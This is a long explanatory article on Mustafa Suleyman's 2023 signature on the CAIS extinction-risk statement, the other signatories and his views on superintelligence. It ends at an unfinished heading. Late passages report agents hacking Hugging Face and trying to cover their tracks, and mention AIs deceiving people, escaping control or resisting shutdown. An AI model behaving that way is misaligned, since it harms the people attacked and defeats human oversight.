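# Mustafa Suleyman, Inflection AI and the 2023 Statement on AI Risk

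## The 2023 statement and who signed it from Inflection AI

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the Statement on AI Risk, which reads in full: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." More than 350 people had signed it by that day, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies that train the most capable AI models.

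Mustafa Suleyman also signed, as chief executive of a younger company, Inflection AI. His signature is a little surprising because later in 2023 he told the Associated Press that he was mainly focused on near-term harms, and that many people had "gotten caught up in the superintelligence framing" (superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks). Knowing how CAIS gathered the names, and whether anyone else connected with Inflection signed, helps in interpreting his signature.

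### Where the Statement came from

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wrote the text, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, published a week later. The idea for a single sentence came from David Krueger, then an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Cambridge. The author's note to his 2026 Fortune commentary, *Rogue AI is already here*, describes him as the Statement's initiator.

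The statement is short on purpose. Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of CAIS, told the New York Times that 22 words could unite experts who disagreed about which dangers were real or what to do about them, and that a long list of proposed measures would have diluted the message (Roose, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, 2023). Two months earlier, another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI models. More than 1,000 people signed it, but few of them worked at the leading labs. The CAIS statement was presumably easier for people at those labs to sign because it contained no call for a pause or any other specific demand.

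CAIS first showed the text to a few well-known researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google that month to speak more freely about AI's dangers. Roose reported that the text then reached several of the major labs, where some employees signed it. The number of signatures from each company therefore partly reflects whether somebody passed the text around inside it.

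The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) says on the web page for its *Statement on AI Risk* that it collected names to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks of AI, and to show experts and public figures who held such concerns how many others shared them. The second aim requires the names to be genuine. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), CAIS checked each signatory "through email confirmation or personal contact". By 2024 the sign-up form asked for a full name, work email address, title and affiliation, and CAIS sent a verification email before adding the signature. Suleyman's entry was still there in January 2026, and a false entry for a well-known chief executive is unlikely to have lasted that long.

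### Inflection AI in May 2023

Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in early 2022. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind, the London AI lab that Google acquired in 2014, and had later been an executive at Google. Simonyan, a former DeepMind researcher, became Inflection's chief scientist, according to Fortune (2023). Hoffman had co-founded LinkedIn. He and Suleyman were both partners at the venture capital firm Greylock, which incubated Inflection.

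Inflection released its first product, a chatbot named Pi, on 2 May 2023, four weeks before CAIS published the Statement. Reuters' *Hoffman and Suleyman's AI startup Inflection launches ChatGPT-like chatbot* (2023) compared it to OpenAI's ChatGPT. In their launch post, *An Inflection point* (2023), the founders, Suleyman, Hoffman and Simonyan, presented Pi (short for "personal intelligence") more narrowly, as a supportive companion that could serve as a coach, confidante or sounding board. They also explained why they had made Inflection a public benefit corporation, whose directors have a legal duty to weigh stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its work affects and against a stated public purpose.

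Pi ran on models that Inflection had trained itself. Alex Konrad reported in the Forbes article *Inflection AI, Startup From Ex-DeepMind Leaders, Launches Pi* that the company claimed to have one of the largest language models in the world. Suleyman therefore signed as the head of a firm that was building the kind of technology the Statement concerns. In that sense he belongs among the lab leaders, though his company was much younger than OpenAI or DeepMind.

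At that point Inflection had announced $225 million in funding, all of it from a first round in early 2022. Inflection AI (2023), in a later press release, named the investors in that round:

- four firms: Greylock, Microsoft, Horizons Ventures and Dragoneer
- six individuals: Hoffman himself, Bill Gates, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, the former Meta executive Mike Schroepfer, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the musician will.i.am

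On 29 June 2023, a month after the Statement, Inflection announced a much larger round of another $1.3 billion from Microsoft, Hoffman, Gates, Schmidt and the chip maker Nvidia (Shin and Kahn, *Bill Gates, along with Eric Schmidt and Nvidia, just minted another A.I. unicorn*, Fortune, 2023). Nvidia was a new investor, so it had no announced stake in Inflection when Suleyman signed.

In March 2024 Suleyman and Simonyan left for Microsoft, which also hired most of Inflection's staff, as Mascarenhas and Holmes reported in The Information. Inflection had about 70 employees at the time, according to the encyclopedia article *Inflection AI*.

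### Suleyman's entry on the list

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) lists Suleyman as "CEO, Inflection AI". He signed early. A copy of the CAIS page saved by the Internet Archive on the afternoon of 31 May 2023 lists him 36th, just ahead of Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of the image-generation company Stability AI.

The list has two categories, "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", and Suleyman is in the second. The 2024 sign-up form had an optional box labelled "I am an AI scientist", so many signers probably chose their own category, though CAIS may have placed the people it contacted personally. Leaders of AI labs appear in both categories. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and OpenAI's then chief technology officer, Mira Murati, are listed as notable figures, while Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, are listed as scientists. Some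 placements are odder. By October 2024 the scientists included a director of marketing science at Meta, and the notable figures included Ray Kurzweil, listed as a principal researcher at Google. Suleyman's category therefore implies little more than that a count of the "AI scientists" who signed should leave him out.

Suleyman is also missing from the press release by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). It named Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei under "CEOs of top AI labs", and separately listed Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as companies whose executives had signed. CAIS gave no reason for leaving out Suleyman and Inflection. Perhaps it did not count a firm with one four-week-old product as a top lab, or perhaps Suleyman signed after the release was ready. The archived copy of the signatory list dates from the following day, so it does not show which explanation is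 right. The omission is not evidence that he didn't sign, since Mostaque is absent from the release too and both men were on the list a day later.

In January 2026, nearly two years after Suleyman moved to Microsoft, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) page still listed him as chief executive of Inflection. CAIS does sometimes update these descriptions. For example, the 2023 copy listed Audrey Tang as Taiwan's "Minister of Digital Affairs", while later copies give the name of a personal website instead. Citing Suleyman's entry as a signature from Microsoft's head of AI would be wrong, because he did not hold that post until ten months after the Statement came out.

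### Did anyone else from Inflection sign?

Suleyman is the only signatory listed with an Inflection affiliation, both in the 31 May 2023 copy of the signatory list and in a copy from October 2024, by which time the Center for AI Safety had added many more names. The claim that several Inflection figures signed therefore appears to be wrong.

Simonyan and Hoffman do not appear on either copy under any affiliation. Four early employees named by CNBC in a 2022 article, which NBC Connecticut also carried, are also absent: Heinrich Küttler, who came from Meta, and Joe Fenton, Maarten Bosma and Rewon Child, who came from Google. Checking by name is useful because a signer could have listed another affiliation, as Gates did with his private office, Gates Ventures.

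Both copies of the list end in a "Show More" button, and no complete version has turned up, so a less prominent Inflection employee could be among the hidden names.

The gap matters much less for the two other founders because of how CAIS orders the list. The order is neither alphabetical nor chronological, and CAIS placed well-known people who signed late near the top. Gates and the US congressman Ted Lieu were missing on 31 May 2023, but by October 2024 they were eighth and seventh. Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, co-founders of Elon Musk's new AI company xAI, were also absent at first and later appeared among the first 30 names. Had Hoffman or Simonyan signed, CAIS would very likely have put them near Suleyman. It is fairly safe to say that neither had signed by October 2024. It is not known why; they may have disagreed with the statement, or nobody may have asked them.

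Other labs had more signatories. *AI poses 'risk of extinction' on par with nukes, tech leaders say* (The Spokesman-Review, 2023) counted 38 from Google DeepMind on the first day. By 31 May the list also had more than a dozen people from OpenAI, along with Anthropic's chief executive, president, four other co-founders and several researchers. Some of this difference is due to size, since Inflection was a small company, and some may come from the way the text spread from lab to lab. Still, Inflection's only signature came from Suleyman, its chief executive. Neither of his co-founders signed, and there is no sign that the company's leadership took a joint position on the Statement.

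### Investors who signed

Some people with financial or professional ties to Inflection signed the statement, but each signed in another capacity. The idea that the company had several signatories may come from counting its investors.

| Person | Description on the CAIS list | Link to Inflection by 30 May 2023 | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa Suleyman | CEO, Inflection AI | Co-founder and chief executive | Yes, by 31 May 2023 |
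| Karén Simonyan | None | Co-founder and chief scientist | Not on either copy |
| Reid Hoffman | None | Co-founder and investor | Not on either copy |
| Demis Hassabis | CEO, Google DeepMind | Personal investor | Yes, by 31 May 2023 |
| Bill Gates | Gates Ventures | Personal investor | Not on 31 May 2023; yes by October 2024 |
| Kevin Scott | CTO, Microsoft | Employer was an investor | Yes, by 31 May 2023 |
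| Eric Horvitz | Chief Scientific Officer, Microsoft | Employer was an investor | Yes, by 31 May 2023 |

Hassabis and Gates are the closest cases, because both had put their own money into Inflection more than a year before the Statement, but neither worked there. Hassabis had co-founded DeepMind with Suleyman and was still running it, so he was both a backer and a competitor of Inflection. His signature is the most prominent one from Google DeepMind, and crediting it to Inflection as well would count it twice. The other individual investors from the first round, Schmidt, Schroepfer and will.i.am, are not on either copy of the list.

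Scott and Horvitz have a weaker link still to Inflection, since the stake was Microsoft's. Scott did, however, say in the June 2023 funding announcement that Microsoft was proud to support the company. He had signed the Statement a month earlier as Microsoft's chief technology officer.

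## What signing the sentence commits a person to

Signing the Statement commits a person only to the views that AI might cause human extinction and that the world should work on making this less likely. Requiring so little agreement helped CAIS unite people who otherwise disagree, but it also means that readers can infer only a little about Suleyman's views from his signature alone.

### The sentence, term by term

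Four phrases do most of the work, and reasonable people can read each of them weakly or strongly.

| Phrase | Weakest reasonable reading | Strongest reasonable reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Mitigating" | Making the risk somewhat smaller, by any means | Removing nearly all of it, even if that means halting AI development |
| "the risk of extinction from AI" | The chance is small, but too large to ignore | Extinction is likely unless people change course |
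| "a global priority" | One of many problems that deserve attention from governments | One of the few problems that governments should put first |
| "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war | It belongs on the same list | It is as dangerous as they are and deserves as much effort |

"Mitigating" is the loosest of these terms. The head of a company that trains large models can count the company's safety research as mitigation, and a campaigner can count efforts to shut that company down.

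"Extinction" is much more precise. Strictly speaking, someone who expects AI to cause a disaster that kills hundreds of millions of people but leaves survivors has no reason to sign. The firmest commitment in the sentence is that a risk of extinction exists, which the word "the" in "the risk of extinction from AI" presupposes. A person who puts the chance at zero, or so near zero that it isn't worth anyone's time, can't consistently sign on any reading.

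The phrase "a global priority" does not require a signatory to rank the risk of extinction above other problems, or even other harms from AI. In its newsletter a week after the statement, the Center for AI Safety listed misinformation, bias, cyberattacks and weaponization as other risks that need addressing.

Readings of the sentence differ most over its comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) favoured a strong reading. Its press release described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War" in the headline and called for "the same level of effort" that the world had put into reducing nuclear risks. Hendrycks went further in an email to the Australian broadcaster ABC, quoted by Vincent in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, writing that "AI poses serious risks of human extinction." None of this wording is in the sentence, so the wording commits CAIS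 and not the people who signed. CAIS's introduction on the signature page is milder, describing the signatories only as people who take "some of advanced AI's most severe risks seriously".

The comparison is also slightly odd. The first half of the sentence is only about extinction, but a pandemic or a nuclear war could kill an enormous number of people without ending the species, so the second half encourages readers to think about large disasters in general.

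### What the sentence leaves out

DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out several of the gaps on the day CAIS published the Statement. Altogether, at least five things are missing:

- **A probability.** Any chance worth reducing will do.
- **A date.** A signatory may be thinking of the next five years or the next hundred.
- **A cause.** The danger could be misuse, meaning harm done by people using AI, or a system that escapes human control. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and is second on the list, had recently described both. According to DW, he set out one route in which a malicious person gives an AI a harmful instruction, and three in which the AI itself comes to pursue harmful goals.
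- **A remedy.** Bengio wanted to forbid AI systems, for the time being, from pursuing goals in the real world. Altman and two OpenAI colleagues had proposed an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, as Roose reported. Both men signed.
- **A duty.** Nobody who signed promised to do, fund or stop anything.

Two people can sign the sentence and still disagree widely about the risk. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 1% chance that AI causes human extinction this century, and Ben thinks there is a 50% chance of it this decade. With about eight billion people alive, Ana's 1% amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so she can reasonably call the problem a global priority, as can Ben. But if each of them spreads the risk evenly over the years from 2023, Ana's estimate comes to about 0.013% per year and Ben's to about 6.7%, roughly 500 times higher. Ana might be content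 with more safety research, while Ben might want every large AI lab to close next month.

### Why CAIS wanted so little agreement

A sentence that Ana and Ben can both sign is useful for showing how many people are worried at all. CAIS called this creating "common knowledge". In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Without common knowledge, a researcher who worries about extinction but believes that few colleagues do may keep quiet, and if those colleagues reason the same way, they all keep quiet. A public list of names can lead them to speak up, even if it changes nobody's mind about AI.

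Hendrycks thought the field was in roughly this position. He told Roose that people wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", and called the Statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. Signing probably carried some risk of embarrassment. A few months earlier, the White House press secretary had laughed at the idea of extinction from AI, as the Center for AI Safety recalled in its newsletter.

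However, the list can only create common knowledge of what all the signatories accept, which is close to the weakest reading in every row of the table. The Statement showed that many prominent people thought the threats from AI were real. Connor Leahy, the chief executive of the AI company Conjecture, went further and told Vincent it showed that this was "commonly accepted". Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led Meta's AI research, had not signed.

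Readers can infer from a signature that the person was willing to be publicly associated with the idea of extinction from AI, and probably thinks the chance is more than negligible. The signature doesn't show how likely the person thinks extinction is, how soon they think it might happen, or whether they support a pause, a treaty or any particular law.

### Bruce Schneier's signature

That inference needs the word "probably", because at least one signatory did not hold the minimal belief. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, signed the Statement, but wrote in a blog post two days after it came out that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction (*On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, 1 June 2023). He thought it posed a risk similar to pandemics and nuclear war, "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and had believed that this was what he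 was signing.

He read the sentence as listing pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI, and agreed that they belonged in the same bucket. He thought the world could surely spend as much effort on AI risk as it does on future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar". So even if "alongside" means equal effort, which seems a strong demand, the commitment can be modest. It depends on whether the signatory has in mind the effort governments actually make on pandemics or the effort they ought to make.

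Schneier was surprised by press coverage such as the New York Times headline "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn" and the BBC's "Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn". Both seem to represent the sentence fairly. If there is a risk of extinction from AI, then AI poses that risk and could lead to extinction, and neither headline implied that extinction was likely or imminent. They were more cautious than CAIS's own headline, which compared the scale of the risk to nuclear war. Schneier's views didn't match the text he had signed, and to his credit he more or less conceded this: "Clearly I should have focused on the word 'extinction'". He added that he should learn not to sign group statements.

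Schneier is a careful reader who writes about risk for a living, yet he took the comparison as the sentence's main point. Somebody signing between meetings could easily have done the same. His case doesn't show that many signatories misread the sentence, though. He may be unusual, and most of the others have not published a similar correction. An observer can't tell how a signatory read the sentence unless the signatory has explained it separately.

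### The March 2023 pause letter

A signature should reveal more when the text contains a definite request. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose one if the labs did not agree quickly. Unlike the Statement, this request could visibly fail, and it did. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported six months later that development was still charging ahead.

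Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei all declined to sign the pause letter but later signed the Statement. Hassabis later explained that a moratorium would only help if the whole world took part, including China, and that he didn't see who would monitor it. Gates also signed only the Statement, saying of the letter that asking one group to pause would not solve the problem. Mostaque, who is listed next to Suleyman among the CAIS signatories, signed both.

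Suleyman does not appear among the letter's well-known signatories, and there is no report that he signed it. He most likely did not, though this is less certain than his signature on the Statement. Seeing a name on the letter early on would not have proved that the person had signed, because the Future of Life Institute admitted in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that people had maliciously added false names before it tightened its checks. Hoffman, another of Inflection's founders, told Axios that the people who wrote the letter were "virtue signaling" and had hurt their own cause.

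Ana and Ben illustrate why the request matters. Suppose an observer thinks a certain executive is equally likely to share Ana's view or Ben's. If 90% of people with either view would sign the Statement, a signature leaves the odds at 1 to 1. Now suppose only 10% of people who think like Ana would sign the pause letter, against 60% of those who think like Ben. A signature on the letter shifts the odds to 6 to 1 in favour of Ben's view, while a refusal shifts them only to 2.25 to 1 in favour of Ana's (90% against 40%). These percentages are invented too, but the asymmetry is realistic. People turn down a definite request for many reasons, including practical ones like Hassabis's, so a missing name is weaker evidence than a present one, and weaker still if nobody asked the person to sign.

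Signatures on the pause letter also revealed less about people's views than its text suggests. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at MIT, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, received 37 responses and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not envision the apocalyptic scenarios that parts of the letter warned about. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Many wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. The sample is small and self-selected, so the exact proportions don't mean much, but Fortune (2023) reported a similar account from Elon Musk, who said he never thought anyone would agree to a pause and just wanted to put his view on the record.

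This makes a signature weaker evidence of what a person believes, but it is still a public position. Vardi signed a request for a pause, so people can fairly ask him to defend it, whatever he thought of the individual lines. Signing the Statement does not commit a person to defending a pause.

### *Pacing the Frontier*

A more recent example, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), falls between the two. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies used it to ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They worried that AI systems might soon do most AI research themselves, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people could understand or control.

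This adds two things that the Statement lacks, a named cause (loss of control through automated research) and a request to a particular government for a particular kind of help. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they did not want a pause but did want the option of one. Nolan also found the wording "slightly vague", which seems right, since it gives no probability, date, or rule for deciding when to use the tools.

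Signing the 2026 text, *Pacing the Frontier*, rules out more than signing the Statement does. Someone who thinks slowing AI down could never be justified can sign the Statement and rely on technical research, but has little reason to sign *Pacing the Frontier*. The later text also makes Dario Amodei's record easier to interpret. He turned down an immediate pause in 2023 and asked in 2026 for the means to slow down later, and his signature on the Statement does not show either position. According to Stan, Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the 2026 text as companies, so the commitment is not only personal.

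The comments help even more than the request. Dozens of signatories added varied notes in a personal capacity. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that to survive, humanity must coordinate to slow down a deadly race, while Dawn Song of Meta stressed AI agents that can find and exploit flaws in real software. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that the text "helps establish common knowledge" about a possible need for coordination. CAIS had a similar aim in 2023, but this text concerns a remedy as well as a worry. If CAIS had collected such notes, Schneier could have explained his reading when he signed.

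Suleyman, by then head of Microsoft AI, was probably not among the first-day signatories. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list from 28 July, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 people, of whom 1,116 worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta. That leaves 18 from all other companies combined, including Microsoft. The list begins with chief scientists and other senior figures, and Suleyman is not among them. He could have signed later, since Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories a few days afterwards, including OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever.

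In June 2026, Suleyman joined Altman and Amodei in signing a public letter to Congress. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), it urged the government to screen sales of synthetic materials that could be used to make bioweapons. The letter is much narrower than the Statement and concerns misuse, so we can't infer from it whether Suleyman expects AI to escape human control. Unlike his 2023 signature, though, it identifies a measure he wants the government to take.

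## Suleyman's views on superintelligence, and whether they fit his signature

Suleyman doesn't appear to have discussed the Statement in any interview or publicly explained why he signed it. However, he has talked many times since 2015 about existential risk, the chance of extinction or another permanent catastrophe for humanity. His remarks fit a weak reading of the Statement fairly well but fit a strong reading badly.

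### 2015 and 2016

On 5 June 2015, eight years before he signed the statement, Suleyman told a London conference that existential risk had become "a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues" and had "completely overshadowed the debate". He was then head of applied AI at Google DeepMind. Mizroch (2015) reported the talk for the Wall Street Journal in *Google on Artificial-Intelligence Panic*.

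Suleyman gave two reasons. He expected AI to be a tool that people direct and limit, like a washing machine or a tractor. He also thought the hype about existential threats was overshadowing AI's potential to help with food insecurity, global warming and income inequality. According to Business Insider's *Google: The artificial intelligence we're working on won't destroy humanity*, he spent several minutes of the talk on slides about impending natural disasters.

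The Journal article made Suleyman sound more dismissive than he was. It opened by saying that Google's researchers thought anyone who talked about AI destroying us all was being "preposterous", but in the quotation further down, he applied that word to talk of consciousness and robot rights.

He also expected human-level AI to take a long time. *General Purpose Learning Machines* (2015), an essay by DeepMind's three founders, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, says human-level AI is not just around the corner. They thought the remaining problems would take "a generation of talented researchers", which would give the field time to work on safety and ethics. In December 2016 Suleyman still put general AI at least a couple of decades away, according to Android Authority's *DeepMind CEO* (2016). Someone who expects human-level AI in 2036 or later can reasonably find existential risk a premature topic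 in 2015 without thinking the risk is zero.

### September 2023

Suleyman wrote *The Coming Wave* with Michael Bhaskar. It came out in the first week of September 2023, and most of his best-known remarks on existential risk come from interviews promoting it. The book is about containment, his word for keeping powerful technologies under human control. In Marketplace's *It's imperative* (2023), he defined containment as always being able to slow down or completely stop a technology. He agreed with the interviewer that the book argues for containment but also argues that it is, to some extent, impossible.

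His reason was that technologies become cheaper and spread. By his estimate, about 20 organisations could train very powerful AI models in 2023, and 200 million people might be able to do so within a decade. He thought one of them would eventually take a dangerous risk. Nuclear weapons have spread much less, but they are expensive and need hazardous materials, whereas software is cheap to copy. Suleyman had planned a more positive book, but became more worried when he looked for technologies that humanity had rejected and found very few. The book proposes audits, the use of choke points to slow development, and an Apollo programme for technical safety research.

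About a week later he was much ruder about existential risk. "I just think that the existential-risk stuff has been a completely bonkers distraction," he told MIT Technology Review, as quoted by Confino in *AI's existential threat is a 'completely bonkers distraction'*. He said there were "like 101 more practical issues" to discuss, including privacy, bias, facial recognition and online moderation. Yet in the same interview he wanted to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI rewrites its own code to become more capable, and suggested that it might need a licence, like handling anthrax or nuclear materials. Many people who worry about superintelligence expect it to arise this way, so Suleyman was dismissing the subject while asking governments to regulate its central mechanism.

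Around the same time, he told the Associated Press that superintelligence lay beyond his "time horizon for prediction".

He gave a fuller account on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice on working on large global problems. The host, Rob Wiblin, asked how to persuade sceptics to take AI safety seriously. Suleyman said that talking about misuse worked well, especially with national security officials, who were used to thinking about hostile groups and threats to the state. He said the "obsession with superintelligence" had not worked, because policymakers found it completely speculative and decided the subject was not for them. He called the obsession a "seismic distraction", if not a disservice, and was particularly tired of the paperclip story, a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips destroys humanity by pursuing that goal.

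At the end, Wiblin pointed out that a problem ten years away could still be urgent if it was hard to solve. Suleyman apologised for seeming to trivialise it and said he had been talking about "the tactics of talking about these things publicly". He called misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers didn't intend, "a super critical issue" and said ten times as many people should be working on it.

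### What he doubted

"Distraction" could express doubt about several different things, and Suleyman didn't doubt all of them equally.

Suleyman had little doubt that AI would become very capable. Marketplace paraphrased him as saying that a machine able to replicate human intelligence could arrive within three years. He also thought that within two years an AI might turn $100,000 into $1 million by running an online business, with minor human oversight.

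He expected the danger later. He told 80,000 Hours he saw no evidence of a runaway intelligence explosion that would require a slowdown, and he stood by "a decade timeframe". He meant this loosely, as "medium term", and thought people were bad at such estimates. He also gave "a nontrivial percentage to some kind of existential threat over a decade".

Suleyman didn't believe that a model would deceive people and escape their control merely because someone had trained it at a large enough scale. He thought the danger would come from what developers chose to build, above all systems that set their own goals and act without oversight, or that retrain themselves. He said Inflection was working on neither. He could therefore expect human-level AI in three years but a serious threat only in ten. That gap depends on developers not building such systems, though, and Wiblin objected that many people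 were already trying to turn models into autonomous agents. Suleyman replied that early versions would not be an existential threat, only the start of a path towards one.

His strongest doubt was whether talking about superintelligence helped in policy. He thought it had been premature in 2015, 2018 and 2020, when it isolated people he wanted as allies, but he conceded that by 2023 fewer people found it crazy.

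### Do the signature and the "distraction" remark contradict each other?

The case that they do goes roughly like this:

1. Suleyman signed a sentence that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.
2. Someone who sincerely signs it thinks that the risk is real and deserves serious attention.
3. Less than four months later, he called existential risk, which includes extinction, a distraction.
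4. Someone who calls a topic a distraction thinks it doesn't deserve serious attention.
5. So he was insincere on one of these occasions, or he changed his mind in between.

Premise 4 is the weakest. A hospital manager can think fire safety is a priority and still complain when it takes up a whole meeting about staffing. Premise 2 can also fail, as it did for Schneier, who signed without giving the word "extinction" much weight. But if Suleyman understood the sentence and meant it, there are four obvious ways to reconcile it with what he said in September.

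One possibility is that he signed with misuse in mind, such as a pathogen engineered with AI's help. The statement doesn't specify how AI might cause extinction, so this reading is consistent with it, and he did tell 80,000 Hours that AI could coach a person through making a pathogen. However, he described the likely result of spreading such power widely as "catastrophe and chaos" for nation-states, which is well short of extinction. When he spoke of an existential threat over a decade, he was discussing systems that escape human control. Concern about misuse therefore probably doesn't explain why he would sign a statement about extinction, even though misuse was what he most wanted to talk about.

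He may instead have accepted the risk but thought it was distant. The Statement doesn't say when the risk might arise, and his "nontrivial percentage" over a decade is reason enough for anyone to sign it. His remarks in VentureBeat that autumn fit his signature even better. He said that some of the darker risks might be distant, small or even unlikely, but that precaution was better than dismissing them outright. That view could explain why he signed, though he didn't give it as his reason.

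Distance doesn't explain Suleyman's scorn. If "nontrivial" meant only a 1% chance over ten years, that would be 0.1% a year, nearly eight times the annual rate for Ana, the hypothetical signatory who expects a 1% chance of extinction this century. The comparison is rough, because Suleyman gave no number and an existential threat need not kill everyone. Still, someone with that estimate has little reason to call the subject bonkers.

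The third possibility is that he objected to how much attention the risk was getting, not to the risk itself. This has the best support, because it is close to what he told Wiblin, and he had made the same complaint in 2015. He told VentureBeat that plenty of people were thinking about far-out risks and plenty about present harms such as algorithmic bias. He thought hardly anyone was looking at a "middle layer" over the next few years, when AI would help bad actors achieve their goals. But if he thought extinction was already getting too much attention, it was odd to sign a public statement bound to bring it more. Perhaps he thought the 22-word statement, which put AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, was sober enough to do no harm.

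A change of mind between May and September is the least convincing of the four explanations. He would have had to drop his 2015 view before signing and then return to it within four months. It also can't explain why, in September, he called existential risk a distraction in one interview and gave it a nontrivial probability in another.

The second and third explanations work best together. Suleyman probably thought that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, that this was about a decade away, and that dwelling on it in public put off the people who could regulate AI. Those views are consistent with the minimal content of the Statement, but hard to reconcile with the view that extinction from AI belongs at the top of governments' agendas. "Completely bonkers" was also a poor description of what he believed.

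### His position by late 2026

In 2023 Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that Inflection was "not trying to build a superintelligence". At Microsoft he is trying to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence", which is supposed to remain under human control. In November 2025 he called superintelligence without such control an "anti-goal". He has also warned of a "silicon species" and said of superintelligence that "if we can't align it we should not build it".

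That last remark goes further than the Statement because it gives a condition for stopping. But Suleyman had made a similar promise in 2023, to step back from autonomy and self-improvement when that became necessary. Neither promise includes a test that outsiders could use to judge when that time had come.

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own models, which Suleyman described as a constitution of sorts. Its overriding aim is to keep humans in meaningful control of AI (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). The models must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways people can understand, and must treat any breach of the code as a failure (Reuters, 2026, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*). The last rule addresses the worry that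 an AI will go to dangerous lengths to finish a task. The models also may not hide their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). The code covers misuse too, banning help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Microsoft had not yet trained any model on the draft. It asked for public comments over six weeks and planned to start using a revised version in 2027. The rules describe how Microsoft wants its models to behave, but training may not produce models that follow them. The rules also don't cover when Microsoft should stop building models. Still, resistance to shutdown is among the first things they aim to prevent, whereas in 2023 Suleyman had treated loss of control as a problem about ten years away.

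Events probably had something to do with this. In July 2026 a swarm of roughly 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at times tried to cover their tracks. Suleyman told Reuters that this was "a warning shot" and that the labs should coordinate to keep control. Less than three years earlier, he had said that systems acting against human control were a matter for ten years' time and beyond. He had also called it "the wrong metaphor" to imagine a model getting out of the box and deceiving people. But he had correctly named autonomy as one of the capabilities that could bring the danger forward.

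Suleyman still disliked talking about extinction. In *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026), he responded to an estimate by Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, that AI has more than a 10% chance of wiping out humanity. Suleyman called it "not really a helpful frame", which is milder than "bonkers" and rejects a way of talking about the risk without disputing the number. He added that people were genuinely concerned about the pace of progress, and that "we don't want to create something that we can't control". He wanted the labs to disclose their models' capabilities to responsible third parties, which is close to the audits he had asked for in 2023.

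His forecasts have changed more. In February 2026 he expected AI to automate most computer work fully within 12 to 18 months. By 7 December he was a little more cautious. AI would exceed human performance on "many, if not most, digital knowledge work tasks", he said, "likely in '27, but certainly by '28" (Lichtenberg (2026), in *No, you can't make Claude or ChatGPT 'suffer'*). Such AI would be narrower than both superintelligence and the machine that Marketplace said he thought possible by September 2026. But his outlook has changed considerably since 2016, when he thought general AI would take at least a couple of decades.

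At the same event he said that safety, alignment and containment were "the only thing that matters". He also said Microsoft was deliberately staying two or three months behind the frontier because being at the very front was so expensive, which sounds more like a business reason than a safety one. He had found the topic of consciousness preposterous in 2015, but it had since become part of his case about control. He argued that a model that first asks how it feels about a situation would be much harder to control, and the draft code accordingly states that Microsoft's AI is not conscious.

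The biggest changes since 2023 are that Suleyman now leads an effort to build superintelligence and treats controlling it as urgent. He still thinks of AI as a tool that people must limit, and still finds it unhelpful to discuss AI in terms of extinction. The closest he has come to giving his own probability is the "nontrivial percentage" he mentioned in 2023.

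## How critics read the signatures of AI company leaders

Suleyman has not explained why he signed, and many commentators in 2023 would not have taken a lab leader's explanation at face value. They had less flattering theories about why people who run AI companies warn the public about AI. Most of these commentators were thinking of Sam Altman and OpenAI, so applying their theories to Suleyman requires inference, and some of the theories fit him much better than others.

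### The warning as an advertisement

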